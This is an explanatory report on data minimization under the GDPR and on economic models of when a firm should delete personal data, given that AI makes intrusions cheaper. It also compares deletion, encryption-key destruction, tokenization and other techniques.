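# Data minimization as a defense against AI-accelerated intrusion

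## What data minimization is and which breach losses it can reduce

Data minimization means limiting personal data to what a stated purpose requires, by collecting less and keeping it for a shorter time. Lawyers and regulators developed the idea to protect privacy, and the European Union makes it a legal duty. It also works as a security measure, because an intruder can copy only what a firm still holds. As AI makes breaking into computer systems cheaper and faster, each stored record becomes more likely to be stolen, which gives firms more reason to ask whether the record is worth having.

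### The legal definitions

The reference text is the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR, 2016), which also binds firms outside the Union when they sell to people inside it or monitor their behavior there. Article 4 defines personal data as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". A natural person is a living human being, not a company. The word "identifiable" makes this definition broad. A location trace, a customer number or an online identifier counts if it points to someone, even indirectly. Storage counts as "processing" under the same article, so a firm that never opens an old file still owes the people in it every duty described below.

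Under a narrower definition of personal data, those duties would no longer apply to some records. The European Commission has proposed amending the GDPR in a package called the Digital Omnibus. In October 2026 the member states agreed on their negotiating position, which the Council of the EU announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026). That position would keep the existing definition, as Lexie White reported in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* for the privacy association IAPP. The member states had not yet negotiated with the European Parliament.

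Article 5 sets out the idea of minimization in two provisions. Article 5(1)(c) requires personal data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the purposes of the processing. Article 5(1)(e), the storage limitation rule, lets a firm keep data in a form that identifies people "for no longer than is necessary" for those purposes, but allows longer periods for public-interest archives, research and statistics. A firm can meet the storage rule by deleting a record or removing whatever links it to a person.

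The two rules overlap in practice. Ireland's Data Protection Commission, in its *Principles of Data Protection*, treats a strict minimum storage period as part of minimization. PANELFIT's *The GDPR Main Principles* (2022), a set of guidelines on the regulation, also treats the rules together, because a time limit is one way of limiting data to what is necessary. The broad sense of data minimization, collecting less and keeping less, follows that reading. Retained data are personal data that a firm still holds, whether or not it still uses them. A dormant record is the record of someone who is no longer an active customer, patient, user or employee.

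Neither rule caps the amount of data a firm may hold. The lawyer Thomas Helbing, in *Data Minimization (Article 5(1)(c) GDPR)*, stresses that the test is the purpose, which the firm may choose as long as it is specified, explicit and legitimate. In the European Commission's example, a car-sharing company may need a customer's name, address and credit card number, and possibly information about a disability, but not the customer's racial origin. A company can comply fully and still be exposed to theft, because every item it is permitted to hold in this example, including the card numbers, is worth stealing.

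A shorter retention period reduces the number of people whose data a thief can steal. Suppose 100,000 customers leave a retailer each year. If the retailer keeps their records for ten years after the last purchase, it holds a million dormant records; if it keeps them for two, it holds 200,000. Asking for fewer details at sign-up doesn't change the number of people exposed, but it reduces what a thief learns about each of them.

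Four other articles attach duties and consequences to the principle:

- Article 25, *Data protection by design and by default*, obliges firms to build principles such as minimization into their systems from the planning stage. Its second paragraph sets the default: only data necessary for each purpose, a limit that applies to the amount collected and the storage period alike.
- Article 32 requires security appropriate to the risk, including encryption where suitable and the ability to restore access to data after an incident.
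- Article 82 gives people a right to compensation for material or non-material damage from an infringement, unless the firm proves that it bears no responsibility at all for the event.
- Article 83 lets regulators fine a firm up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for violating Article 5, and up to half those amounts for violating Article 25 or 32.

The maximum fine for holding data without need is therefore twice the maximum for breaching the security duties of Article 32, although a security failure can also breach Article 5's own security principle, which carries the higher maximum. Regulators setting a fine must also consider how many people the infringement affected and what categories of data it involved, both of which depend on what the firm had kept.

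### From fair records to hazardous ones

*Records, Computers and the Rights of Citizens* was an early American proposal for privacy rules on computer records. An advisory committee to the US Department of Health, Education, and Welfare, led by the computer scientist Willis Ware, published it in July 1973. It proposed a code of fair information practice with five basic principles, which barred secret record systems, gave people a way to see their records, correct them and stop their reuse without consent, and required organizations to keep data reliable and guard against misuse. The principles set no general limit on how much data an organization could collect.

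Limits on keeping data appear further down, among the detailed safeguards. HEW's committee wanted organizations to delete data from computer-accessible files "when the data are no longer timely", to publish how long they kept data, and to let people contest whether keeping them was necessary. The deletion rule comes right after a rule on accuracy and fairness in decisions about individuals, which suggests the committee worried more about outdated facts, such as an old debt that makes someone lose a benefit, than about theft.

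Limits on collecting personal data were already common in national approaches to privacy by 1980, when the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) made them an international principle. The OECD's *Guidelines on the Protection of Privacy and Transborder Flows of Personal Data* (1980) said that "there should be limits to the collection of personal data" and that data should be relevant to their purpose. The accompanying memorandum did not specify the limits, but mentioned restricting collection to the minimum necessary. Some of the experts who drafted the guidelines doubted that a relevance requirement belonged in privacy protection at all.

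The same memorandum contains an early version of the security argument. The OECD experts wrote that it may be necessary to erase or anonymize data that no longer serve a purpose, because an organization can lose control over data that no longer interest it, creating "risks of theft, unauthorised copying or the like". The guidelines were non-binding, but they became the foundation for most national data protection laws, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Data Protection Principles for the 21st Century* (2022). When the OECD (2013) revised them, it observed that breaches of personal data had become common. It added a duty to notify authorities of significant breaches but left the collection and relevance principles unchanged.

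Firms meanwhile had an economic reason to ignore the advice. Storage was cheap, sorting out what to delete took effort, and old data might turn out to be worth money. The security writer Bruce Schneier (2016) attacked that reasoning in *Data Is a Toxic Asset*, after a year of large thefts. Schneier argued that personal data are dangerous to keep because they are intimate, because companies, governments and criminals all want them, because networks are hard to defend, and because failing to defend them is damaging. Schneier also wrote that "a sufficiently skilled, funded and motivated attacker will always get in". If that is right, deleting a record protects it better than defending the network that holds it. AI tools that supply skill cheaply increase the number of attackers who fit Schneier's description.

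Stored data can remain a hazard for decades. One of Schneier's examples is the theft of records from the US Office of Personnel Management, the federal government's personnel agency, which came to light in 2015. Some of the records were decades old. The agency could have moved older files offline or onto a separate network, at some inconvenience to the officials who consulted them. In *data is the new toxic waste* (2020), on the site Craphound, the writer Cory Doctorow adds that criminals store and recombine leaked data, so details from one company's breach can make the next company's breach worse for the same people. A firm therefore cannot judge the danger of storing a data field from its own database alone.

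Schneier's essay argues from examples of bad breaches and doesn't estimate how likely a typical firm is to suffer one or how much a typical record earns. Within weeks, lawyers at the firm Seyfarth objected in *Is Data Really a “Toxic” Asset?* (2016) that the label "sensationalizes the data-security conversation". They had a point about the metaphor, because nobody pays for toxic waste and plenty of firms profit from customer records. Schneier concedes as much when he discusses Ashley Madison, a dating site for people seeking affairs, from which intruders took customers' real names and card numbers in 2015. The site could have deleted the identifying details after processing each payment. That would have made the company safer but reduced its revenue, since it could not have charged a recurring monthly fee, and customers who forgot a password would have had more trouble getting back in.

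### Three kinds of loss

The GDPR's definition of a personal data breach includes the destruction, loss or alteration of data as well as unauthorized access and disclosure, so it covers both a copied customer file and a wiped server. Minimization affects the two very differently, so it helps to divide the losses from an attack into data theft, disabled systems and payment fraud. A single intrusion can cause all three.

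Data theft means copying data out of the victim's systems. Holding less data directly reduces the loss, since a deleted record cannot be stolen. But deleting half the database saves less than half the cost of a theft, because the firm must pay investigators and lawyers whether the thief took ten thousand records or ten million. Deletion reduces the part of the cost that rises with the number of records exposed, such as notifying people, compensating them and answering their calls. Dividing that part by the number of records exposed gives the loss per record, which is roughly what the firm saves for each record it deleted before the theft. Minimizing personal data does not protect source code, product designs or contract terms. These can be as valuable to a thief as a customer list, and no privacy rule requires a firm to hold less of them.

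An intruder can disable a firm's systems by encrypting or wiping its computers, often to demand a ransom for restoring them. The loss comes from the interruption, as when a factory stops, a hospital turns patients away, or staff spend weeks rebuilding machines. A retailer loses the same day's sales whether it holds two years of customer records or ten. Smaller databases may be somewhat quicker to restore, but recovery depends mainly on working backups and spare capacity. Backups conflict slightly with minimization, because the ability to restore data that Article 32 calls for usually means keeping a second copy, which a thief can also take. Many extortionists now threaten both to leave systems locked and to publish stolen files, and holding less data weakens only the threat to publish.

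Data minimization can reduce losses from payment fraud, the diversion of money, when the criminal relies on stolen customer details. Schneier reports that the British telecommunications company TalkTalk admitted that criminals had used customer information from its 2015 breach to commit fraud. If the company had held fewer details about fewer people, the criminals would have had less to work with. Minimization does not help when an impostor uses a plausible email or a cloned voice to persuade an accounts clerk to pay a fake invoice, because that fraud requires no customer database. The company that deletes data is also not always the one that benefits. A shop that deletes its old records protects banks it has never dealt with, while a bank that holds very little data can still lose money to an impostor who uses details from another company's breach.

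### Who pays for a theft

The firm that loses the data bears part of the cost. Schneier put TalkTalk's losses at £60 million (about $83 million at the time) and more than 100,000 customers, and its share price also fell. Lawsuits and regulators' fines can add to these losses. If the firm has cyber insurance, the insurer covers some of the cost, up to the policy's limits, and recovers the money over time through all its policyholders' premiums. Insurance therefore gives a firm a reason to delete records only if its premium depends on how many records it holds.

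The people whose records are stolen also bear some of the losses. They lose money to fraud and spend time repairing the damage. Some suffer harm that money can't repair, such as when a theft exposes an affair or gives a foreign government an official's personnel file. Other companies lose money too, because banks refund fraudulent charges and replace cards, and lenders write off loans that impostors took out in someone else's name.

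Economists call harm from a breach an externality when it falls on other people and the firm does not pay for it. Its size depends on the liability regime, the rules that decide who pays for a breach, how much they pay, and what must be proved. Article 82 of the GDPR makes the firm compensate customers for some of their losses, but only if the firm infringed the regulation and the infringement caused the damage. If the firm met its obligations, the victims of a theft may have to bear their own losses.

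A record can cost society more than it earns and still be worth keeping for the firm, because the firm may not bear all the damage from a theft. The firm's expected cost is the chance that the record is stolen multiplied by what the firm would lose, plus the small expense of storing and protecting it. The record may earn money through repeat sales, advertising, fraud checks or a use that nobody has thought of yet. Keeping it is a net loss for the firm when the expected cost exceeds those earnings. AI-assisted intrusion raises the chance of theft, and courts, regulators and insurers influence how much of the damage the firm bears.

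## Economic models of how much data a firm should keep

A firm should keep a record while v is greater than p × c, where v is what the record earns the firm in a year, p is the chance that an intruder steals it that year, and c is the loss per stolen record. It should delete the record once v is smaller. The best-known economic models address related questions, such as how much to spend on security, who should pay for accidents, and how much data an online business will collect. They help test the rule because they show what p and c depend on.

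### The rule and a worked example

Suppose a breach costs a firm a fixed amount F, for investigators, lawyers and repairs, plus c for each of the n records it holds. If the yearly chance of a breach is p, the expected yearly cost is p × (F + c × n). Deleting one record reduces that by p × c and leaves p × F unchanged, so the fixed costs, however large, affect the decision only when a firm considers deleting a whole database. For example, a clinic with 1,000 patient records, a fixed cost of $1 million and a 2% yearly chance of a breach expects to lose $20,000 a year in fixed costs. That averages $20 a record, but deleting half the records would save none of it.

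The value v is what the firm would lose without this record. That can be far less than revenue divided by the number of customers, because a sales forecast built on nine million purchase histories is about as good as one built on ten million. But v should also include the chance that someone finds a use for the record later, since deletion is permanent and the firm can always put it off.

In a hypothetical example, a retailer holds ten million records and faces a 2% chance each year of a theft that takes all of them. The loss per stolen record is $4, so each record costs the retailer an expected $0.08 a year.

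| Records | Number | Yearly value of each | Expected yearly cost of each | Worth deleting once p passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active customers | 4 million | $10.00 | $0.08 | never |
| Dormant | 4 million | $0.25 | $0.08 | 6.25% |
| Old | 2 million | $0.03 | $0.08 | 0.75% |

Only the old records earn less than they cost. The retailer gives up $60,000 a year in value by deleting them but avoids $160,000 in expected losses, for a net gain of $100,000. That is small for a company whose active records bring in $40 million a year, so a manager might reasonably give other work priority.

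The retailer deletes its dormant records once p passes 6.25%, about three times its starting level. It keeps the active ones at any p, because even a certain theft every year would cost $4 a record against $10 earned. More frequent attacks alone therefore change only what it does with dormant data. Active records would become a burden only if c rose far above $4, to more than $500 at a 2% chance of theft or $50 at a 20% chance.

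The same arithmetic gives a retention period. Suppose a customer's record is worth $1 in the first year after the last purchase and half as much in each year that follows, as addresses and tastes change. At an expected cost of $0.08, the retailer should keep it for four years. If p rises from 2% to 8%, the expected cost rises to $0.32 and the retailer should delete the record after two years.

### Buying security instead

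A firm can protect itself against theft by spending money on security instead of deleting data. Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, modeled how much it should spend. They split the expected loss into the probability of an attack, the probability that the attack succeeds (the vulnerability), and the loss if it does. The firm can't influence attackers, and the loss is a fixed sum for a given "information set", such as a customer list. The firm chooses only how much to spend on lowering the vulnerability. Each extra dollar helps less than the one before, so the firm stops when another dollar would cut the expected loss by less than a dollar.

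For two broad classes of assumptions about how well security spending works, Gordon and Loeb proved that the best budget never exceeds 1/e, or about 37%, of the expected loss. If the retailer's 2% is its risk before any extra security, the ceiling is about $294,000 a year for its per-record losses. Deleting the old records lowers it to $235,000. *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016), a managers' guide to the model, reports that mathematicians have extended the 37% limit to many more cases and that other researchers have found cases where it fails.

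Under the assumptions in the guide's worked example, an imaginary maker of household appliances should spend $4 million protecting a $100 million database with a 20% chance of a breach, but only $3 million protecting an equally valuable one with an 80% chance. Spending reduces risk fastest where defenses are weakest, so the firm runs out of worthwhile improvements to the second database sooner. The $4 million still leaves a 4% chance of a breach of the first database. The p in the keep-or-delete rule is this remaining chance, after the firm has bought all the security worth buying.

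Under other assumptions, Gordon and Loeb found that extremely vulnerable data may not be worth protecting, because protection costs too much for what it achieves. This finding matters more if AI makes some old systems nearly indefensible. The firm in their model then bears the risk, but a firm that can delete the data could do that instead. Gordon and Loeb come close to this idea in an aside about a computer buried in concrete thirty feet underground, which is perfectly secure but useless. Deleting data also gives up its use in exchange for security, but costs much less.

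Gordon and Loeb could leave out deletion because their model doesn't include what the data earn. Farrow (2016) observes in *Defining Losses in the Gordon and Loeb Model* that they gained their insights by separating information sets from the rest of the firm's activity. The model also covers only one period. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (2025) points out that a static model can't address when to invest. Timing matters for retention too, since a 2% yearly risk of a breach compounds to about 18% over ten years.

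The enormous variation in breach size is a harder problem for any expected-cost rule. *The Extreme Risk of Personal Data Breaches & The Erosion of Privacy* (Wheatley, Maillart and Sornette, 2015) studied breaches from 2000 to 2015 and estimated that one exposing more than 50,000 items had a 10% chance of exposing more than ten million. A few huge breaches therefore dominate the average, and a firm can't learn much about its own risk from a run of small ones. Gordon and Loeb exclude catastrophic losses because they assume a firm that cares only about averages. A firm that a single large breach could ruin has reason to delete more data than the rule suggests, because a breach can't expose more data than the firm holds.

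### When more data attracts more thieves

The rule treats p as independent of how much data the firm holds. *Digital Privacy* (Fainmesser, Galeotti and Momot, 2022) drops that assumption. In its model, an online business chooses what share of its users' activity to store and how much to spend on protecting it. Users then decide how much to use the service, and outsiders decide whether to try to get the data. An attack gains an outsider more when the business stores more, and is harder when protection is better. The number of attackers in equilibrium equals the amount of stored data divided by the level of protection.

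If a business leaves its protection unchanged, the number of attackers it draws and the harm each one does both grow in proportion to the data it stores, so the total damage to users grows with the square of that amount. Storing twice as much data, for example, quadruples the damage.

For the retailer, this roughly doubles the cost of a record. If p rises in proportion to n, the last record adds 2 × p × c to the expected loss, or $0.16 a year, since it also makes the theft of every other record slightly more likely. Fixed costs now matter too, because a smaller database means fewer breaches. With F at $5 million, they add another cent. Real firms probably fall between $0.08 and $0.17, because a thief who wants a particular company's customer file responds to its size, while an extortionist who scans the internet for an unpatched server and locks whatever is behind it does not.

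In the model, attacks hurt the business because users who fear misuse spend less time on the service, so it has a reason to protect what it collects even if no court fines it. The effect depends on users knowing what the business stores, and Fainmesser and colleagues acknowledge that people who don't read the terms won't react to them. Earlier, D'Acquisto, Naldi and Italiano (2012) looked at the choice from the customer's side in *Personal data disclosure and data breaches*. They found a single best level of disclosure, at which the benefit of a more personal service just balances the added risk of loss. Customers can apply that reasoning when they fill in a form, but they seldom decide how long the company keeps the answers.

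Fainmesser and colleagues also find that collecting data and protecting it reinforce each other. A business that earns more from data does more of both, and better protection makes it profitable to collect more. A legal minimum for security can therefore backfire by encouraging a business to hold more data. In the worked example, a rule that forced p down from 2% to 0.5% would cut the expected cost of a record to $0.02, and the retailer would start keeping old records worth $0.03. In the model, such a rule can leave users worse off, but only when the minimum is not far above what the business would have chosen and the business is moderately dependent on data. A business that relies on subscriptions or commissions tends to collect and protect too little from society's point of view, so a security minimum helps its users.

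The proposed remedy combines a minimum security standard with a financial charge that makes data costly to hold, either a fine proportional to the harm users suffer or a tax on the data collected. The tax avoids lawsuits but requires a way to measure the data. Gigabytes would be a poor measure, since an hour of video may reveal less about a person than one line of a medical file. The model also describes a monopoly. A business with close competitors might lose users faster after a breach, so it would have more reason to be careful.

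### Harm the firm does not pay for

The retailer's $4 may be only part of the harm. Suppose a stolen record does $20 of harm to the person it describes, and the firm's $4 is compensation for part of it. The other $16 is an externality. Counting the full $20, society would want the dormant records deleted once p passes 1.25%, but the retailer keeps them until p passes 6.25%. At the starting level of 2%, each dormant record earns $0.25 a year and causes $0.40 of expected harm, so the four million of them cost society a net $600,000 a year while remaining profitable to the retailer. (If the $4 paid for letters and call centers instead, it would come on top of the $20, and the 1.25% would fall to about 1.04%.)

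The gap is widest when the people in the database are not the firm's customers. *Why the Equifax Breach Should Not Have Mattered* (Lohstroh, 2018) discusses the credit bureau Equifax, which lost the details of as many as 143 million Americans in 2017. Equifax sells information about consumers to other businesses, so most of the victims had never chosen to deal with it and could not punish it by leaving. A credit bureau also cannot replace a stolen birth date or Social Security number the way a bank can replace a stolen card number.

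Lohstroh nonetheless rejects deletion as the main answer, arguing that so many identity details have already leaked that restricting access to the rest achieves little, and that lenders should stop accepting such details as proof of identity. Cryptographic proofs would make a copied Social Security number useless to an impostor. This would lower the rule's harm per record, but it would not help someone whose medical history or private messages a thief can publish.

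*Data Pollution* (Ben-Shahar, 2018), a workshop draft by a University of Chicago law professor, compares leaked data to industrial emissions. Customers don't bargain for better data protection, partly because they can't see how a company guards its files and partly because they pay for fraud through card fees and prices that are the same for careful and careless people. Ben-Shahar is wary of outright limits on collection, which could suppress valuable uses, and prefers to put a price on data. Even a small tax would make firms reconsider keeping data they don't need. Firms know better than any government what their data are worth, and a tax lets them decide which data to keep.

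Ben-Shahar would most naturally levy the tax when a firm collects data. A firm couldn't recover the tax by deleting the record later, so the tax would discourage new collection but give firms no reason to delete old records. A yearly charge on stored records would do both. In the example, a charge of $0.32 a record, which is 2% of the unpaid $16, would make the retailer act as if it bore the whole harm. Any charge above $0.17 would make it delete the dormant group. Ben-Shahar admits that nobody can measure the social cost of data as rigorously as economists measure that of carbon.

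The other way to set the price is to impose a fine after a breach. Ben-Shahar suggests a fixed sum for each person exposed, equal to the expected harm. For Social Security numbers, the draft cites an average loss of about $1,500 per victim of identity theft and a 14% to 30% chance that exposure leads to it, which implies a fine of $210 to $450 per person. If the retailer's records have a 2% chance of being stolen each year, the upper figure adds $9 a year to the cost of keeping each one, almost as much as the $10 an active customer's record is worth. The retailer's obvious response would be to delete the Social Security number and keep the rest of the record.

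Those figures are rough. The draft also cites a finding that only 14% of identity theft victims lose any money of their own, because banks absorb most of the losses. If several companies leak the same number, charging each one the full amount would overstate the damage, so Ben-Shahar proposes that their combined fines equal the total harm.

Liability rules also affect how much data a firm keeps. Under negligence, a firm pays for a breach only if it was careless. By the standard test, which Judge Learned Hand gave in 1947, a defendant is careless if a precaution would have cost less than the probability of the accident multiplied by the harm. If deletion counts as a precaution, its cost is the lost value v, and Hand's formula becomes the keep-or-delete rule with the victims' harm in place of the firm's loss. At a 2% chance of theft, keeping the dormant records would be negligent because the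 value lost by deleting them, $0.25, is less than the expected harm, $0.40.

If courts ask only whether a firm's security was reasonable, a firm with good security owes nothing for a theft, however many records it held. The economist Steven Shavell described the general problem in 1980. A negligence rule makes people careful, but they still do too much of a risky activity because they don't pay for the accidents that happen despite their care. Strict liability makes the firm pay for the harm whether or not it was careless. It would raise the retailer's c to $20 without a judge having to work out what a customer record earns. Victims would still have to prove their harm and trace it to one breach among many, which is why Ben-Shahar favors fines by a public authority over private lawsuits.

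European judges have been skeptical of leaving the balance to firms. In 2014 the EU's Court of Justice struck down a law that obliged telecom companies to store records of their customers' communications for up to two years. *New Data Security Requirements and the Proceduralization of Mass Surveillance Law* (Zuiderveen Borgesius and Arnbak, 2015) explains that the court tied the required security to the quantity of data, their sensitivity and the risk of unlawful access. These three factors correspond closely to n, the harm per record and p. The court also objected that the law let companies weigh the cost of security when deciding how much to provide.

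Liability of any kind has less effect on a firm that cannot pay, which Shavell called the judgment-proof problem. If a company with $15 million in assets faces strict liability of $20 a record, a breach of 750,000 records bankrupts it, so its owners have nothing further to lose by keeping more than that. The problem is greatest for small firms with large databases. Ben-Shahar would require these firms to buy insurance, so that they pay for the risk in advance through premiums.

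A premium that ignores the number of records has the opposite effect. Suppose the retailer has such a policy and pays the first $1 million of any loss, while the insurer covers the next $50 million. A theft of all ten million records costs $40 million, or $4 each, so the first 250,000 use up the retailer's share. The insurer pays for the rest, so the retailer has almost no incentive to delete records, and even the ones worth $0.03 are worth keeping. The incentive returns if the loss exceeds the policy's limit, because the retailer then pays for each additional record. Ben-Shahar expected insurers to inspect their customers' defenses and set premiums accordingly, which would reward better security but not necessarily smaller databases.

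### What AI changes

AI can affect every quantity in the rule, and some of the effects favor keeping data. The clearest reason to expect a higher p is that attacks become cheaper. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025) models an attacker who proceeds only when the expected gain exceeds the cost, and predicts that AI will increase attacks by lowering that cost. For simplicity, the model assumes that the attacker gains exactly what the victim loses, which fits stolen money better than stolen records. A thief who copies a customer file leaves the original in place and may earn far less from the copy than the customers lose.

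Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025) explain in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* which firms should worry most. An attack is worth the profit per victim multiplied by the number of victims, minus the cost of finding a weakness and building a tool to exploit it. Attacking a program with 10,000 users is cheaper than attacking one with ten million, but not a thousand times cheaper, so criminals have concentrated on widely used software. If large language models cut that cost, obscure programs become worth attacking too. On this reasoning, p rises fastest for firms that attackers used to ignore, and a small company's lack of past breaches is poor evidence about its future risk.

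AI also reduces the cost of sorting stolen data. Carlini and colleagues searched half a million emails from 150 employees of Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001. A conventional scanning tool found slightly more than 300 passwords, and just under 70% of what it flagged was correct. A language model found more than 600, and over 95% of what it flagged was correct. From all of one employee's correspondence, a model also inferred that he was having an affair with a colleague, which no search for keywords or number patterns would reveal. The password search cost $60 to $100 with the cheapest suitable models, compared with $1.50 for the conventional tool. Searching the whole collection for personal secrets would have cost several thousand dollars. The researchers expected these early 2025 prices to fall.

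Old archives lose some of their protection as a result. In a release of 83,741 scanned pages about the Kennedy assassination, some of them handwritten, a model correctly identified 708 Social Security numbers. Conventional text recognition followed by a scanning tool found 142. A firm with boxes of scanned forms or years of old email may have unknowingly relied on nobody reading them all. Cheap sorting raises p for such files because they become worth stealing. It also raises the harm from each theft, since a criminal can tailor a threat to each victim instead of selling the collection in bulk.

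Defenders have AI as well. Bono (2026), in *The Adversarial Discount*, models both sides in a formula that reduces to Gordon and Loeb's approach when attackers do not respond to defenses. With b as the chance of a breach before either side uses AI, A as the factor by which AI multiplies the attacker's power, and D as the strength that AI adds to the defense, the chance of a breach is

b × A / (b × A + (1 − b) × (1 + D)).

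If b is the retailer's 2% and the retailer adds no defenses, attackers becoming twice as powerful raises the chance of a breach to 3.9%. They must become about 3.3 times as powerful to raise it to 6.25%, the point at which the retailer would delete the dormant records. If the retailer adds defenses with D equal to 1, attackers must become about 6.5 times as powerful to reach that threshold. Bono does not estimate A or D for real firms, so the formula shows how stronger attacks and defenses offset each other but does not predict which will have the larger effect.

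D does not stay fixed, however, because attackers use their own AI against whatever defenses they meet. They evade a good detection system or flood a good team of analysts with false alarms, and the more a firm has deployed, the more an attacker gains by undermining it. Bono calls this loss of effectiveness the adversarial discount. Defense still works if the loss is slow, because AI attacks then stop being profitable. It also works better when a warning at one entry point improves detection at all the others. Without that sharing, a large organization spreads its defenses thinly over many entry points, and the benefit of each dollar spent on defense shrinks toward zero.

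The logic of Bono's model gives deletion an advantage over other defenses, although the model does not include deletion. Attackers invest according to what they stand to gain, and a smaller database offers them less. They also cannot weaken the protection that deletion provides, because the record no longer exists.

AI's effect on v is the least certain. The language models that let a thief find secrets in old email can also help the email's owner find sales leads, answer customers or train its own model. If such uses raised the value of the retailer's dormant records from $0.25 to $1, the retailer would keep them until p reached 25%, so AI would have led it to keep data longer despite making theft more common. AI can also make an individual record less valuable. Fainmesser and colleagues suggest that large platforms can predict many traits of new customers from basic information, using patterns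 learned from past customers. A retailer with a good enough model of its customers loses little by deleting one more purchase history.

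## Ways of holding less data, and experiments on what is lost by it

Each way of holding less data gives up some use of the data, and that lost use is the v in the keep-or-delete rule. The benefit to the firm depends on how intruders break in. Encrypting a disk prevents a thief who steals it from reading the data, but the system decrypts records for anyone who logs in, including someone with a stolen password. The table compares seven methods by what an intruder with a valid employee login would still see.

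| Method | What the firm does | What the login still shows | What the firm can no longer do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not collecting | Leaves a question off the form, or asks for an age band instead of a birth date | Nothing about the missing detail | Use the detail, now or later |
| Scheduled deletion | Erases records at a set age | Younger records, and any copies the deletion missed | Win back old customers or study long trends |
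| Destroying encryption keys | Encrypts each record with its own key, then erases the key | Every record whose key still exists | Read an expired record, even in an emergency |
| Tokenization | Swaps a value such as a card number for a stand-in and keeps the original in a separate system | The stand-in and the rest of the record | Use the original without going through the other system |
| Pseudonymization | Replaces names with codes and keeps the linking list elsewhere | Detailed histories without names | Contact a person from the working copy |
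| Processing on the user's device | Runs the software on the customer's phone and leaves the data there | Whatever results the phone sends back | Pool customers' raw data or find new uses for them |
| End-to-end encryption | Stores data that only customers' devices can decrypt | Who contacted whom, when and how much they sent | Search the content, or restore it for a customer who loses the key |

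The most reliable way to hold less data is not to collect a detail at all, since there are then no copies to track down. But this is hard to reverse. A retailer that later decides it needs birth dates can ask new customers, but probably not the ones who have left. Other data may also reveal the missing detail. A pharmacy that never asks about pregnancy, for example, still has records of the purchases that reveal it.

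### Why deletion often fails

Suppose the retailer deletes customer records two years after the last purchase. One customer, Anna, bought a pair of boots in March 2024 and never came back, so in March 2026 a scheduled job removes her row from the order database. Other copies remain:

- The retailer keeps nightly backups for a year, so the last one containing Anna expires in March 2027. If engineers restore an old backup before then, her row returns to the live database.
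- The analytics team's copy identifies customers by email address instead of customer number, and the deletion job doesn't match it.
- A marketing analyst exported a list of boot buyers to a spreadsheet and left it in a shared folder.
- Anna once emailed customer service a photo of her receipt, which is still in the mailbox.
- A mailing company and a delivery company have her name and address, and delete them on their own schedules.
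- A model that predicts returns learned from her order, along with millions of others.

An intruder who logs in as the analyst can still find Anna's data. The retailer can fix part of this problem by repeating past deletions each time it restores a backup, and by requiring vendors to delete the data and confirm that they have done so. It could also keep backups for a shorter time, but then an intruder could quietly corrupt the data and wait, and the last clean backup may expire before the retailer notices.

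*Formalizing Data Deletion in the Context of the Right to be Forgotten* (Garg, Goldwasser and Vasudevan, 2020) defines complete deletion by comparing two worlds, one in which Anna gives the retailer her data and later asks for deletion, and one in which she never deals with the retailer. Deletion is complete if the retailer's stored data, and its communications with everyone else, are the same or nearly the same in both.

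Few firms could meet that standard. The retailer would have to remove Anna's influence from the returns model and never have given her address to the delivery company. Garg and colleagues also describe a weaker version, which lets a firm share data if it makes reasonable efforts to pass on deletion requests. Both versions go further than the GDPR, which Garg and colleagues read as requiring a firm to delete the data but not what it has derived from them. Derived data still matter for security because some machine-learning models memorize their training data.

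Under this definition, a firm must also keep track of each person's data from the start, since it cannot delete data it cannot find. The definition assumes that the firm is honest, because in general no firm can prove to a customer that it kept no secret copy.

In 2025, regulators examined how organizations handle erasure requests. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, published the results in *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026). Thirty-two authorities took part and 764 organizations answered a questionnaire, according to *Delete and Disclose*, a summary by the law firm McCann FitzGerald. Many organizations reported good practices, such as a dedicated legal or compliance team, but the EDPB also said it had found challenges to full implementation. A questionnaire can't reveal copies that an organization has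 forgotten, and a team that answers requests does little about dormant records, whose owners seldom ask for erasure.

### Keeping data out of reach

Destroying encryption keys addresses the backup problem. The retailer encrypts Anna's row with a key that it uses for nobody else, so every backup of the row is encrypted too. When her two years are up, it erases the key, which makes the row and its backups unreadable. If it used a single key for the whole database, erasing that key would make everyone's data unreadable. The analyst's spreadsheet stays readable because it contains decrypted data, and the method fails if a copy of the key survives in a backup.

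*Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025), a guide to wiping storage devices from the US standards agency NIST, covers this technique. It gives more guidance on destroying the keys than the 2014 edition it replaced. It also clarifies when a firm may be able to rely on keys that someone else manages. That matters for cloud storage, where the firm may have to trust a provider to have erased every copy of a key.

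Tokenization suits values that a firm needs to use but not to read. A customer types her card number into a form run by the retailer's payment company, which stores the number and returns a random token. The retailer saves the token and sends it back to charge her. An intruder with a stolen customer-service login sees a token that is useless at any other shop, but could still abuse it if the login allows refunds. The payment company holds the card numbers of many shops' customers, which makes it a more attractive target.

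Pseudonymization protects less. Analysts can study purchases by customer 48213 without learning her name, but anyone who knows a few of her purchases can identify her if her history is unusual enough. Pseudonymized data is still personal data under the GDPR.

Processing data on the user's device leaves little to steal from the firm, but phones have limited memory. *MemArena* (2026), a test of personal assistants that run on a device, estimates that one person's spoken conversations approach a million tokens (word fragments) within a few months. *Will My Assistant Remember My Allergy?* (2026) notes that the stored form of every past conversation can rival the model in size within weeks. The assistant must therefore discard some of what the user has said before the user asks questions that may depend on it. If the user mentions on Monday that penicillin gives them a rash and the software discards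 that remark, its medical advice on Friday may be unsafe.

End-to-end encryption lets the firm store and deliver data without being able to read it. Any feature that needs the content, such as search or an AI summary, has to run on the customer's device. An intruder inside the firm sees only the traffic records, unless they have stolen the login of someone who can publish a new version of the app, because a doctored app could copy messages after the device decrypts them.

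### How much data recommendations need

Recommendation systems were an early test of how much data a service can do without, because researchers can measure their errors exactly. In *Operationalizing the Legal Principle of Data Minimization for Personalization*, Biega, Potash and colleagues (2020) used data from about 2,500 people in MovieLens, a film-rating dataset, each with at least 45 ratings. Their system learned from all the ratings of 70% of these people. For each of the other 30%, it was given between 1 and 100 ratings and predicted others that the researchers had withheld.

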